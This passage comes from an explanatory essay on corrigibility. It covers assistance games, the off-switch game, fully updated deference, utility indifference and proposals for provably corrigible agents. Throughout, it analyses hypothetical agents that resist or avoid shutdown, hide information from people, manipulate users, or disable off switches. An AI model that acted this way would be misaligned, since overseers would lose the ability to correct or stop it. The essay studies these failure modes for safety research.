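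Relaxing the other assumptions would often weaken deference further. If asking itself lowers the payoff, or Harriet sometimes makes mistakes, Robbie has a further reason not to ask, besides the difference in information. The assumption that both players follow the best pair of policies is also hard to meet. Garber and colleagues prove that deciding whether any pair can reach a given average payoff is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. A real agent and person might settle on a worse pair, with more deference or less. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adapts the same game to argue that a suitable set of utilities can guarantee corrigibility.

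The proofs show that an agent helping people could still have a reason not to ask them, even if psychologists could remove every error from people's reports of what they want.

### An assistant that limits what the person sees

Robbie can affect Harriet's answer by choosing what she sees before she gives it. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies when an assistant that shares a person's payoff would interfere with her observations. An action counts as interference if it leaves her with less information than another action that otherwise has the same effects.

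In one example, a person asks for a list of the available versions of a software package. The assistant knows which versions will work with her other software, but it can't tell her. Its best policy is to hide the ones that won't work. The shortened list seems to contain less information, but if she knows the assistant's policy, she learns from the list which versions will work. Emmons and colleagues prove that if we judge the assistant's whole policy in this way, instead of judging each action separately, there is always a best pair of policies without interference.

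Emmons and colleagues also prove that the assistant never needs to hide anything if it has no private information, or if it can send the person unlimited free messages. In one example without private information, the best assistant turns error logging back on so that the person can see whether an installation worked. By contrast, the partly informed raters' judgements trained a system to hide its errors. Emmons and colleagues still expect interference to matter in practice, because messages take time to read and people sometimes misunderstand them.

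An assistant may also interfere to learn what the person prefers. Suppose she is choosing between two computers with ordinary processors, and the assistant wants to know whether she would prefer one built for graphics chips. It could make one of them look like a graphics machine and see which she picks. This would help with later decisions, but she would be making the current one based on false information. The assistant wouldn't need to do this if it and the person could communicate freely.

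A person's errors can also give an assistant a reason to tell her less. Suppose a noisily rational person with β = 1 is choosing between two settings for a command. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The full manual tells her the exact value, while a short summary tells her only which setting is better. With the manual, she picks the better setting 73 per cent of the time when it is worth 1 and almost always when it is worth 7, so her choices are worth about 3.86 on average. With the summary, she treats the better setting as worth 4 and picks it 98 per cent of the time, which raises the average to about 3.93. The assistant should give her the summary, though the gain is small and depends on this model of how people err.

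In a simulation with five products, Emmons and colleagues gave the person and the assistant information about different attributes. The more information the assistant had that the person lacked, the more products it had reason to hide from her, although hiding too many left her own information unused. When she chose almost at random, the assistant's best policy was to hide four of the five products, which in effect made the choice for her.

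In these examples, the assistant interferes for the person's benefit, but the interference still makes her answer a weaker check on its plans. Suppose Robbie wants to book a hotel and shows Harriet only the reviews that support its choice. If she approves, Robbie learns little about whether the reviews it left out would have changed her mind.

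## What happens to deference as the agent learns more

Robbie has a reason to defer only while Harriet can tell it something about U that it doesn't already know. The longer it works for her, the less she has left to tell it. Benavoli and colleagues, restating the principles behind assistance games, describe the machine as only "initially uncertain" about what people want. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that such a machine will stop deferring once it has learned enough, and that it may resist shutdown even earlier because it expects to learn. Russell rejects this argument.

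### How learning lowers the tolerance for errors

Suppose Robbie's beliefs about a hotel form a bell curve with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 20. Robbie then gathers evidence, such as Harriet's remarks about similar hotels. Each piece gives a reading of U that is typically off by 20 in either direction. If the readings average 10, the mean stays at 10 and the curve narrows.

The table shows how this affects deference. The last column gives the highest error rate at which Robbie will still defer, calculated from the earlier formula, L / (L + G), rather than taken from a published source.

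| Readings so far | Standard deviation | Chance that U is below 0 | Gain from asking if Harriet never errs | Highest error rate at which Robbie defers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 31 per cent | 3.96 | 22 per cent |
| 3 | 10 | 16 per cent | 0.83 | 7 per cent |
| 15 | 5 | 2.3 per cent | 0.04 | 0.4 per cent |

Suppose 5 per cent of Harriet's answers are misleading. At the start, a refusal would lower Robbie's estimate of the booking's value from 10 to about −9, so Robbie would defer. After 15 readings, a refusal would lower it only to about 6.6, so Robbie would book without asking. Harriet is as reliable as before, but Robbie now has more evidence to weigh against her answer.

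Robbie gains less by asking the human as its belief distribution narrows, even if she never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plot this decline for distributions with several different means, and the gain falls towards zero in every case.

### Learning first and deciding afterwards

Yudkowsky also objects that the agent can choose to learn. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* imagines an AI that considers three goals equally likely to be the right one. No single outcome is nearly best for all three. The AI starts to pursue the first goal and sees its programmers approach the shutdown button. It takes this as evidence that the first goal is wrong, which leaves the other two at 50 per cent each.

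Arbital sets out the AI's options in symbols, but invented numbers make them easier to compare. Suppose the AI achieves 100 if it pursues the right goal and 0 if it pursues the wrong one. People know which goal is right but are less capable, so they would achieve 70 without the AI.

| What the AI does | Average value |
|---|---|
| Pursues one of the two remaining goals | 50 |
| Divides its effort between them | 50 |
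| Shuts down and leaves people to pursue the right goal | 70 |
| Avoids shutdown, finds out which goal is right, then pursues it | 100 |

Without the last option, the AI would shut down, even though it is more capable than the people who take over. The case for shutting down gets stronger as the number of possible goals grows. With a thousand equally likely goals that have nothing in common, the AI's best guess would be worth only 0.1, and people would only have to do better than that. Arbital mentions an exception for goals that combine well. If the only possibilities were paperclips and staples, an AI that made plenty of both would probably do better on average than people.

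The last option removes the AI's reason to shut down. People have the advantage only because they know which goal is right, and the AI can learn this by studying them. With these numbers, it does better by avoiding shutdown if it could identify the right goal more than 70 per cent of the time by studying people. Once it has learned all it can, or "fully updated", it no longer has this reason to defer.

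The AI can resist shutdown even before it settles on a goal. Although it can't predict which goal it will settle on, since it would already favour that goal if it could, it can predict that it will settle on one and then pursue it better than people would. Shutdown would prevent this, so expecting to learn more later gives the AI a reason to avoid shutdown now.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made a similar concession, that an agent with another source of information might disable its switch and learn more before deciding. If the agent is considering a single action, doing this helps it only when the person makes mistakes. In the hotel example where U ran from −40 to 60, deferring to a Harriet who errs 10 per cent of the time is worth 15.4. If Robbie could read her old messages and misjudge her preference only 2 per cent of the time, deciding for itself would be worth about 17.5.

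Other sources can also help when Robbie has more than one option. If Harriet correctly refuses a booking, she is left with none, which is worth 0, but Robbie might find a different hotel worth 40 after reading her messages. That possibility would give Robbie a reason to keep her from switching it off before it finished reading.

### Uncertainty that never goes away

One reply is that no agent will ever fully update, because no amount of evidence can uniquely determine a person's preferences. Robbie could watch Harriet book modest hotels for a lifetime and still give odds of 7 to 3 that she prefers them to grand ones.

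But this kind of uncertainty gives Robbie no reason to defer. Robbie acts on the average of the remaining possibilities, as it did when it booked the grand hotel without asking.

Arbital considers whether designers could exploit this by making the AI believe that it can't learn the right goal by observation. But the AI defers only if it thinks people would act differently depending on which goal is right, and if they would, it can learn by watching them. If people would act the same way regardless, and their actions serve every goal fairly well, the AI can probably find something that serves every goal better.

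The reply works better for questions that Harriet can answer but Robbie can't answer from past evidence. Her bookings at the hotel that assigns rooms by lot left three possible values for a street room: −10, 10 and 30. If these are equally likely, L is 3.3 and G is 13.3, so Robbie will defer if at most 20 per cent of her answers are misleading. New questions like this one may keep arising.

Harriet's preferences may also change. Suppose a hotel's value to her drifts by about 6 between Robbie's readings, and each reading is typically off by 20. The standard deviation of Robbie's estimate then never falls below about 10, however many readings Robbie takes. If the estimate's mean is 10, Robbie will always tolerate an error rate of at least 7 per cent from Harriet.

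An agent that expects new questions and changing preferences would therefore keep consulting people, but only about matters it considered open. It would not ask about a mistaken belief it was confident in.

### An agent that has learned the right preferences

A defender of assistance games can accept that deference fades and still deny that this is a problem. If the AI in Arbital's example is right that people would do worse without it, shutting it down would be bad by their own standards. An agent that knew Harriet's preferences perfectly would ignore her only when she was making a mistake, and she would be better off for it.

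On this view, the main question is whether the agent will learn the right preferences. There is reason for optimism, because the agent has an incentive to learn them in order to achieve its goal, and a more capable agent should make fewer mistakes about them. It also has reason to be patient. If it expects to be active for a million years, a year of study takes a millionth of its time. That would be worthwhile if the study had more than about a one in a million chance of doubling everything the agent later achieved.

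The argument also concerns an agent that has learned nearly everything it can, and most agents will be far from that point. In *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander gives the example of a babysitting robot that takes the children to the park on Saturdays. One Saturday the park is on fire, and the mother barricades the door and screams at the robot to stay. A robot with a fixed routine would try to get past her, but one that is unsure what she wants would conclude that she doesn't want the children to go, and would stay at home.

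Yudkowsky's side accepts much of this. Arbital says that if designers could write a prior that reliably led an AI to what people truly value, they could build the AI, let it improve itself at any speed, and trust the result. But then they wouldn't need it to accept correction. Designers want an off switch because they don't know how to write such a prior. An agent that is uncertain about people's preferences still needs a way of learning that leads it to what they truly value. If it settles on something else, it still loses its reason to defer.

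### When the evidence leads to the wrong place

Suppose the hotel in the first table is really worth −5 to Harriet. Robbie mistakes her politeness about hotels for enthusiasm, so its readings are 15 too high on average. They still average 10, and every figure in the table stays the same. After 15 readings, Robbie is nearly 98 per cent sure that she would like the hotel and will defer only if fewer than 0.4 per cent of her answers are misleading. Robbie can't tell from its confidence whether it has learned her preferences or misread them.

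Harriet might still be able to correct Robbie, because it gives some probability to the truth. Suppose again that 5 per cent of her answers are misleading, and that Robbie thinks the errors are independent. One refusal lowers its estimate to about 6.6, and a second brings the estimate just below zero, so Robbie will drop the plan if it hears both refusals before booking.

But Robbie may instead think she refuses good hotels because of a lasting false belief that she can't afford them. In that case, it learns nothing new from a second refusal, and its estimate stays at 6.6 no matter how often she says no.

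The problem is worse if the agent assigns zero probability to the truth. In Alexander's illustration, an AI is certain that it should fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour, but it isn't sure which colour that is. People urge it to let them switch it off, arguing that they would then fill the universe with good things, probably including a lot of that colour. The AI asks them which colour it is, learns that it is red, kills everyone and makes red paperclips. It is uncertain and eager to learn, but only about the colour. Carey's agent with the sign error had the same defect, because it was unsure of θ but never considered that its formula might be wrong.

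A careful agent might notice that its list of hypotheses was incomplete. Suppose it believes that people press the off switch by mistake one time in 200. The chance of four independent mistaken presses in a row would then be about one in 1.6 billion, so it would be more sensible for the agent to suspect that it had left out a hypothesis, and to look for one that explained why people were so alarmed. This is a good reply if designers can build an agent that looks beyond its own list. It doesn't help if the list already includes an explanation that makes the presses unsurprising, such as a misunderstanding that all these people share. The agent would also have to stop for long enough for people to press the switch four times.

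People could try to repair the agent instead of persuading it. Arbital argues that the agent would have a reason to resist this too. If Harriet's engineer wants to correct how Robbie interprets politeness, Robbie can foresee that the repaired version would turn down hotels like this one. Robbie currently estimates that this would leave Harriet worse off by 10 each time.

Arbital suggests that the agent would instead need to believe that whatever it concludes about its goal will be wrong, even after allowing for this, and that people will do better. This is hard to arrange, because an agent that learns it is mistaken normally corrects the mistake and trusts the result. Arbital compares the agent's situation to Death in Damascus, a puzzle in decision theory. A traveller must stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, an excellent predictor, has told him that whichever city he chooses will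 be the wrong one. Some unusual decision theories can represent his situation, but Arbital doesn't claim that any of them yields an agent that accepts shutdown.

### Russell and Yudkowsky's exchange

Russell responded to Alexander's essay, and Yudkowsky answered him. They argued first about whether anyone can build such an agent. Alexander had written, on MIRI's behalf, that nobody knows how to make modern AI systems play assistance games, because developers train them by rewarding good results and can't write a goal into them directly. Russell replied that this holds only for systems based purely on deep learning. AlphaZero, which mastered chess and Go, also uses an old-fashioned search through possible moves, and future systems might combine learning with parts that engineers can program.

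Yudkowsky conceded the point for clear goals in artificial settings such as board games, but doubted that it extends to things in the outside world. Engineers can reward a system for what a webcam shows, he said, but they don't know how to direct it at the actual paperclips in front of the webcam. Directing a system at a person's preferences is presumably harder.

They also disagreed about how much it helps to have a machine learn preferences instead of having people write them down. Alexander had described this as moving the problem up a level, since someone now has to write the rules for learning. Russell compared the task to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number, where nobody can guess the answer but people can write a method for calculating it and prove that the method works. Yudkowsky agreed that a correct rule for learning preferences is almost certainly much simpler than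 the preferences themselves. But he argued that this doesn't help with shutdown, because an agent with a slightly wrong rule will still refuse to let anyone correct it.

A method for computing square roots is valuable because we can check its answers by multiplying. But if a method for learning preferences were flawed, people would most likely notice when the agent did something they disliked, and by then the agent might no longer accept their objection as evidence.

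Russell's main reply was that the agent would let itself be switched off. An agent that starts with a broad prior will act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing while it has more to learn. He applied the off-switch game to the option that Yudkowsky's argument relies on, avoiding shutdown and continuing to learn. If that might do any harm, for instance by using scarce resources or blocking a railway line, the agent should propose it and let people decide. Russell asked what the problem would be if it were certain to be harmless.

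This works if people decide without error. Otherwise it faces the same threshold as any other proposal. Suppose the AI thinks that continuing to learn has a 99 per cent chance of being worth 30 more than shutting down, and a 1 per cent chance of being worth 20 less. G is then 29.7 and L is 0.2, so the AI will let people decide only if fewer than about 0.7 per cent of their decisions are mistaken.

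Yudkowsky replied that an agent stops learning well before it is certain. It stops when it no longer expects further evidence to be worth the trouble, and it can predict when that will happen. In the first table, for example, asking an error-free Harriet after 15 readings gains Robbie only 0.04. If a question bothers her by as much as 0.1, Robbie will stop asking, although there is still about a 1 in 44 chance that she would dislike the hotel.

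Alexander did not judge between them, but suggested that they disagree about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct. Russell said that MIRI's example requires a prior that gives zero probability to everything except paperclips in three colours, which no sensible designer would use. He added that if the prior excluded the truth but included something 0.1 per cent different, people would still get at least 99.9 per cent of the possible utility, probably far more than they could achieve unaided. Yudkowsky answered that every learning rule anyone knows how to state will settle on an average far from what people value, so maximising it would destroy everything they care about.

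Russell's figure assumes that a small error in the agent's model causes only a small loss. Suppose Robbie has scored a thousand hotels and got 999 right. If its one mistake was to give the worst hotel the top score, it will book that hotel every time. Designers would need to show that the agent won't act on its errors, and Russell didn't show this in the exchange. Yudkowsky also didn't show that every learning rule ends in disaster. An agent that learned from what people say as well as what they do would have overwhelming evidence that they don't want to be killed.

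### Whether small errors correct themselves

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher quoted in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025), is more hopeful. He argues that a corrigible agent would prefer to build other agents that share its overseer's preferences, even if it doesn't yet share them perfectly. Small errors would then shrink from one generation of agents to the next, like a ball rolling towards the bottom of a basin. The post calls this picture misleading and describes the basin as an abstract way of thinking about ordinary engineering, in which people test a system, find what is wrong and fix it.

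Unlike the fully updated agent, Christiano's agent is already corrigible. A Robbie that wanted to match Harriet's preferences, whatever they turned out to be, would welcome a repair to how it interprets politeness if it believed her engineer's diagnosis, whereas one that relied on its own interpretation of the evidence would reject that diagnosis. Whether small errors shrink therefore depends on what the agent does when its overseer disagrees with its model.

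Later papers on the off-switch game mostly attach conditions to its result. According to *The Veto Variable*, the result requires the agent to have calibrated uncertainty about its goal, meaning that it is as confident as its evidence warrants. The paper itself argues that an agent has reason to count human override as a loss whatever its goal is. That argument applies to agents that regard their goal as settled, which would include a fully updated agent.

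Benavoli and colleagues analyse a signalling game that ends after one decision. They leave for later work the repeated game, in which the agent would keep learning between decisions. In that game, Harriet could respond to what Robbie learns, for instance by testing its judgement on cheap hotels before trusting it with expensive ones.

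## Ways to secure deference without perfect access to preferences

To prove that an agent will defer, designers must make assumptions about how it reasons and what it knows. Neth argues that this creates a dilemma. If they assume that the agent maximises expected utility, is certain to update its beliefs correctly and has perfect access to people's preferences, they can prove that it defers, but perhaps no real agent will fit that description. Weaker assumptions cover more agents but prove little, since even a small chance of a misleading answer removes the guarantee. Some set of assumptions might be weak enough to cover nearly every plausible agent and still strong enough to prove something useful, but Neth doubts that anyone can be confident of finding one while so little is known about future agents.

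Designers can keep an agent that learns preferences and work out when it will still accept shutdown. They can also give the agent a reason to accept shutdown that doesn't depend on preferences.

### What the person has to do

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) treat shutdown as a sequence in which the agent acts, the person decides whether to ask for shutdown, and the agent responds. Their example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. It might manipulate a user into staying, or open a new chat window after the user has told it to stop.

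One proposal requires the agent to meet three conditions. It must be obedient, meaning it would shut down whenever the person asked. It must ensure that the person is vigilant, meaning she asks for shutdown whenever, given what she knows, letting the agent continue looks worse for her on average than shutting it down. It must also be cautious, meaning that shutting it down would be worth at least 0 to her on average.

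An incautious agent could make itself indispensable. Suppose Robbie moves all Harriet's travel documents into an account that only it can open. Letting Robbie carry on is now worth −20 to her but switching it off is worth −50, so a vigilant Harriet leaves it running.

Together the three conditions guarantee that the agent doesn't leave the person worse off on average. Whenever carrying on looks worse to her than shutdown, she asks for shutdown and gets it. Otherwise, she gets either shutdown or something at least as good on average. Her overall result is therefore at least as good as if she shut the agent down every time, and the caution condition guarantees that doing so is worth at least 0.

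Vigilance requires less than perfect access because it allows mistakes in one direction. Harriet can refuse any number of hotels she would have liked, as long as she never approves one that looks bad to her. In Neth's example, Harriet caught every bad booking but blocked two good ones in a hundred, which gave Robbie a reason to book without asking. An obedient Robbie would ask anyway, and Harriet would get 39.7 on average instead of 40. She would give up a little value for a guarantee that doesn't depend on Robbie's opinion of her answers.

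Assistance games need more than this. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent in such a game will shut down whenever it should if it knows the person's values by the time it decides, controls whether it shuts down, and knows everything she has observed, and if she never asks for shutdown when carrying on would be better. The first condition is close to perfect access, and the last rules out the mistaken refusals that vigilance allows. On these results, an agent that works out for itself when to stop needs a more reliable person than an agent that simply obeys does.

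An agent can shut down whenever it should without being under anyone's control. For example, a chatbot could trick users into asking for the opposite of what they want, and then do the opposite of what they ask. If a user came to care only about being obeyed, this chatbot would be worth −1 to them, while switching it off would be worth 0. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent protects people against every such change in what they care about exactly when it is obedient and keeps them vigilant, provided the change doesn't make them less vigilant.

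Building an agent that meets the conditions is much harder. Carey and Everitt propose choosing the plan with the highest reward among the plans that satisfy all three. But to check vigilance and caution, the agent would have to know how good each outcome is for the person, and they acknowledge that an agent with this knowledge would hardly need instructions. They suggest some substitutes. AI advisers could debate a plan in front of the person, engineers could inspect the agent's workings for signs of lying, and a penalty on large or irreversible effects could replace the caution check. They expect existing methods to fall short in some cases, because the theorem requires the person to be vigilant with certainty.

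The conditions also permit some manipulation. An agent could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, and a vigilant person would let it continue because the combination was good for her overall.

### Learning the goal from one signal

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, look for assistance games in which a person can make her goal clear with a single move. In their example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more, with the person going first. One possible shape needs both new blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correctly placed block is worth 1 and each misplaced block −1.

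Suppose the robot thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that she wants the first shape, and she does. If it interprets her move as though she were working alone, it expects someone who wants the first shape to place her block at the side every time, and someone who wants the second to do so half the time. When she places her block at the side, the probability of the first shape rises to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3.

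The robot still considers the second shape more likely, so it puts its own block on top. If she had put hers on top, it would have put its block at the side. It builds the wrong shape either way, and she can't prevent this even though she makes no mistakes.

The robot does better if it assumes that the person is placing the block to show which shape she wants. Someone who wants the second shape could use either position, but placing the block on top is the clearer signal because nobody who wants the first shape would do it. The robot can then take a block at the side to mean the first shape. This lets a fully rational person get either shape, whatever the robot believed at the start, as long as it hadn't ruled one out.

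Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this reasoning gives the best possible result in any game where each goal has its own signal and signalling carries no penalty for the person. The robot can also compute its moves quickly, which is rarely possible in assistance games. But a less careful person sends a weaker signal. Applied to this example with the setting used in their plots, their formulas imply that a block at the side raises the probability of the first shape to only 31 per cent when the person has β = 1, and to 71 per cent when β = 5.

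The robot also has to be right that she is signalling. The table shows the average payoff if one person in five wants the first shape and nobody makes mistakes.

| | The person signals | The person works as though alone |
|---|---|---|
| The robot treats her move as a signal | 2 | 1.2 |
| The robot assumes she works alone | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Earlier researchers had raised a similar worry about robots that read meaning into people's actions. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that such a robot responds more to what a person does, even if its model of her is inaccurate, and so gives her more control. This is true once she has learned how the robot interprets her actions. Until then, she can do worse with it than with a robot that takes her actions literally.

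### Wiring shutdown in

An agent hard-wired to shut down on command can obey without learning anything about preferences. Carey tests this on the agent with the sign error, which has a one in ten chance of believing that a harmful action must be good. The person can start by ordering the safe action, which a correct agent takes for a value of 1. If a faulty agent starts the risky action instead, she orders a shutdown, which is worth 0. The average is 0.9, whereas without the wiring no way of giving orders would produce a positive average.

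But the agent knows about its own wiring, so if there is a way to reach its goal in which the button doesn't work, the faulty agent takes it. It expects people to order a shutdown by mistake occasionally, so it sees the button as a small risk with no benefit.

Designers could reward the agent for shutting down, but if the reward is large, even an agent that is right about human preferences will shut down instead of doing useful work. In 2010, Stuart Armstrong proposed utility indifference, which sets the reward at exactly the utility the agent would have expected from continuing. For example, if an agent expects a utility of 50 from its plans and 0 from being switched off, it receives an extra 50 when someone switches it off, so it has no reason to seek or avoid shutdown.

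In Carey's simple version of this idea, the designers set the reward equal to what the agent expects once it reaches the point where the button works. The result depends on whether the agent gains or loses slightly by avoiding that point.

| Design | What the faulty agent does | Best average result for the person |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-wired, and can't avoid the button | Shuts down when ordered | Above 0 |
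| Hard-wired, and can avoid the button | Avoids it | Below 0 |
| Hard-wired, with a large reward for shutdown | Shuts down, as does the correct agent | 0 |
| Indifferent, and avoiding the button costs a little | Shuts down when ordered | Above 0 |
| Indifferent, and avoiding the button gains a little | Avoids it | Below 0 |

The last case is realistic because an agent might find another use for the button's parts. Designers could keep adjusting the reward so that the agent stayed exactly indifferent, but then its preferences often would not determine what it did. They could also tell it to follow the person whenever it was indifferent. As Carey points out, it would then follow her wherever shutdown was possible, so there would be little point in giving it any autonomy.

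In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues found related gaps, which Carey and Everitt summarise. An indifferent agent needn't preserve equipment that it uses only during shutdown, make sure the person gives the right instruction, or avoid building helpers that ignore shutdown. It plans its first move as if nobody will ever switch it off, so it will sell the wire to its off switch if the wire is worth 1 as scrap.

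A variant from 2016, causal indifference, closes some of these gaps. The agent plans both for an order to shut down and no order, as though something beyond its control will determine which happens. If it loses 100 by failing to shut down when ordered and gives the two cases equal weight, it won't sell the wire for 1. It also has no reason to build disobedient helpers, but it has no reason to tell Harriet what she needs to know to decide well either. Carey and Everitt can prove that such an agent meets their conditions only by assuming that its indifference leaves her vigilant.

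### Ranking deference above the task

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Aran Nayebi makes deference an objective in itself and gives it more weight than task success. The agent scores each course of action on five objectives, multiplies the scores by weights α₁ to α₅, and maximises the total.

| Objective | How the agent scores |
|---|---|
| Deference | 1 for waiting for the person's decision, −1 for acting at once or switching itself off |
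| A working off switch | A penalty for any change in the chance that the switch works |
| Truthfulness | 1 if everything it says is true, −1 otherwise |
| Caution | A penalty for changing how well it could later pursue a range of other goals |
| The task | The value of the result to the person, between −B and B |

The weights have to be far enough apart that the agent never gains by giving up a higher objective for a lower one. Waiting scores 2α₁ more than acting at once. In return for acting, the agent could gain at most 2α₃ in truthfulness, α₄ in caution and 2Bα₅ in the task. It therefore always waits if

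α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅.

Similar conditions protect truthfulness and caution. By Nayebi's first theorem, when these conditions hold in a one-round off-switch game, an agent following any best policy waits for the person whenever it can, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and avoids irreversible steps, and it does the task as well as possible within those limits.

In Neth's hotel example, where U ranges from −10 to 90, B is 90. Weights of 3,000, 2,000, 1,500, 1,000 and 1 meet the conditions if every irreversible step incurs the full caution penalty of 1. When 2 per cent of Harriet's answers were misleading, Robbie gained 0.32 by booking without asking, but with these weights it would lose 6,000. The calculation doesn't involve Harriet's error rate or how her knowledge compares with Robbie's, so neither kind of imperfection affects whether Robbie waits.

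Robbie now asks Harriet even when her answer is no use, which can leave her worse off. If she says yes 60 per cent of the time whatever the hotel is like, a booking that would have been worth 10 on average is worth only 6 after Robbie asks. Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit to people are logically independent in general. A Robbie that always asks can do harm if Harriet approves bad hotels, and one that never asks can do good if it happens to choose well. To guarantee a benefit, Nayebi adds Carey and Everitt's conditions that the person is vigilant and that shutdown does no harm on average.

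A real system would probably have to learn these scores from data, with some error. Nayebi proves that the chance of a failure, such as acting without permission or lying, is at most proportional to the error. Suppose the learned score for deference can be wrong by 0.01 and everything else is perfect. With the weights above, that error is multiplied by 3,000, so the total can be wrong by 30. The theorem then guarantees only that the chance of failure is at most about 28 per cent, though the true rate could be far lower.

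The theorem for agents that act over many steps has a more restrictive condition. The margin protecting each safety objective must be greater than 2γ/(1 − γ) times the largest score the agent could get in one step, so that later gains can't make it worth breaking a rule now. The margin for caution is at most α₄, and the largest score is more than 4α₄ because the three weights above α₄ are all bigger, so the condition can hold only if γ is below 1/9. Such an agent values a reward two steps away at less than 1.3 per cent of the same reward now. Planning a holiday, or any other task with many steps, requires a much higher γ, so the theorem doesn't cover agents that do this.

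Somebody could also tamper with the agent to replace its objectives. Nayebi proves that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary altered agent will ever misbehave, though an auditor can feasibly check its behaviour over a limited number of steps.

### Putting a price on unsafe actions

*The Oversight Game* leaves the original agent unchanged and trains a layer around it to decide when to ask a person, while the person learns when to oversee. Both lose points if the agent does something unsafe, and a smaller number each time it asks or she oversees. Designers don't need to know the person's full preferences, but they need a list of unsafe actions for every situation.

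The person can't stop the agent if it chooses to act without asking, so her protection depends on the agent having a reason to ask. According to one theorem, under certain conditions, the agent can't gain by switching from asking to acting unless the person is no worse off. This is true by definition when they share a single reward, as in the experiments. According to another theorem, if the two can avoid every unsafe action, some pair of policies does so with the least asking and overseeing, and neither the agent nor the person can reduce that burden alone without giving up safety.

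In one experiment, William Overman and Mohsen Bayati trained an agent to cross a small grid and then put lava on its usual route. The penalty was 50 for an unsafe step and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing, so a check was worthwhile if it reduced the chance of an unsafe step by more than 0.4 percentage points. The simulated overseer knew nothing about the goal and picked a random move that avoided the lava. After 2,500 rounds of training, the rate of unsafe steps had fallen from about 15 per cent to zero. The agent and the overseer intervened about half the time at the start and 28 per cent of the time at the end.

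This is encouraging given the overseer's ignorance, because someone who can recognise danger may be useful even if she couldn't do the task herself. But the designers had included the lava in their list of unsafe actions. If they had left it out, neither player would have lost anything when the agent entered it, and the agent would have had no reason to accept the penalty for asking. The list only partly states what people want, so an omission from it causes the same failure as an omission from a reward function.

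An agent that is sure of its goal may see human override only as an obstacle, so designers have to give it a reason to consult humans. *The Veto Variable* analyses the agent's incentive to avoid override and finds that even a correct goal of promoting human welfare doesn't remove it. Such a goal rules out destroying humanity, but the agent might still gain by influencing the few people who can stop it.

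In this analysis, an agent that is certain of its goal may still value oversight if it expects people to catch its mistakes in pursuing that goal. Robbie might know exactly which hotel Harriet wants and still ask her to check the dates. This is a reason to defer only if Robbie believes that she will catch more errors than she introduces.

### When stopping does harm

In the hotel examples, a refusal leaves Harriet where she started, but Carey and Everitt mention that suddenly switching off a system that controls an electricity network could be dangerous. A switch-off could also be ineffective if the system had already passed its work to other agents. Carey and Everitt think shutdown should ideally mean that the agent stops influencing the world and hands control back responsibly.

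Under the caution condition, the agent has to deal with the danger of a harmful stop in advance, by not taking control of the network until people can safely take it back. If it keeps a safe handover possible, it can obey an order to hand over control without first deciding whether the order is wise. An agent allowed to refuse when stopping looked harmful would judge the order with the same model that might be faulty.

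Designers also have to decide whose orders count, which none of the proofs about obedience settles. Carey and Everitt accept that users sometimes make harmful requests, and that designers then have to limit users' control. For example, the self-driving car shouldn't stop on the motorway because a toddler asks it to. They suggest that some form of democratic control might be better than leaving the choice to one user or company, though a democratic process could also make inappropriate requests.

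### Deference in current systems

AssistanceZero, the Minecraft assistant, is a working system that tracks its uncertainty about what a person wants. But a wrong guess does little harm in a video game, and success there doesn't show that the system would accept an order to shut down.

Developers usually train language models differently. As Nayebi describes it, RLHF and Constitutional AI (training guided by a written set of principles) combine every norm into one learned score. Obedience and usefulness both add to that score, so there is no guarantee that the model will put obedience first when the two conflict. A single score also doesn't indicate how uncertain the system should be, and an agent that keeps only its best estimate of a person's utility acts as though it were certain.

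A designer can instead try to use the instructions to rank the agent's objectives. In the shutdown tests with maths problems, Grok 4 complied in all but a few trials once the experimenters told it that shutdown took priority.

Nayebi argues that developers could build the five objectives into current language models. They could measure deference by the probability the model assigns to stopping, and truthfulness by checking its statements against reliable sources. So far, the proposed measures of truthfulness and caution work on conversations of about 4,000 tokens (word fragments). Agents that use tools for hours would need richer training data.

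Overman and Bayati tested their approach on tasks closer to ordinary use. They built 144 scenarios in which an assistant with access to email, payments or smart locks receives incomplete instructions. In one, a user asks it to place a first trade on a cryptocurrency exchange without saying what to buy or how much. They trained one language model with about 30 billion parameters to decide when to ask, and another to act as the overseer. They report that the two learned to coordinate and that safety violations fell.

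In this test the overseer trained alongside the agent and shared its reward, so the overseer could learn which questions deserved attention. A person who gets the same questions between meetings may approve them without reading them. Overman and Bayati leave tests with human overseers to future work.
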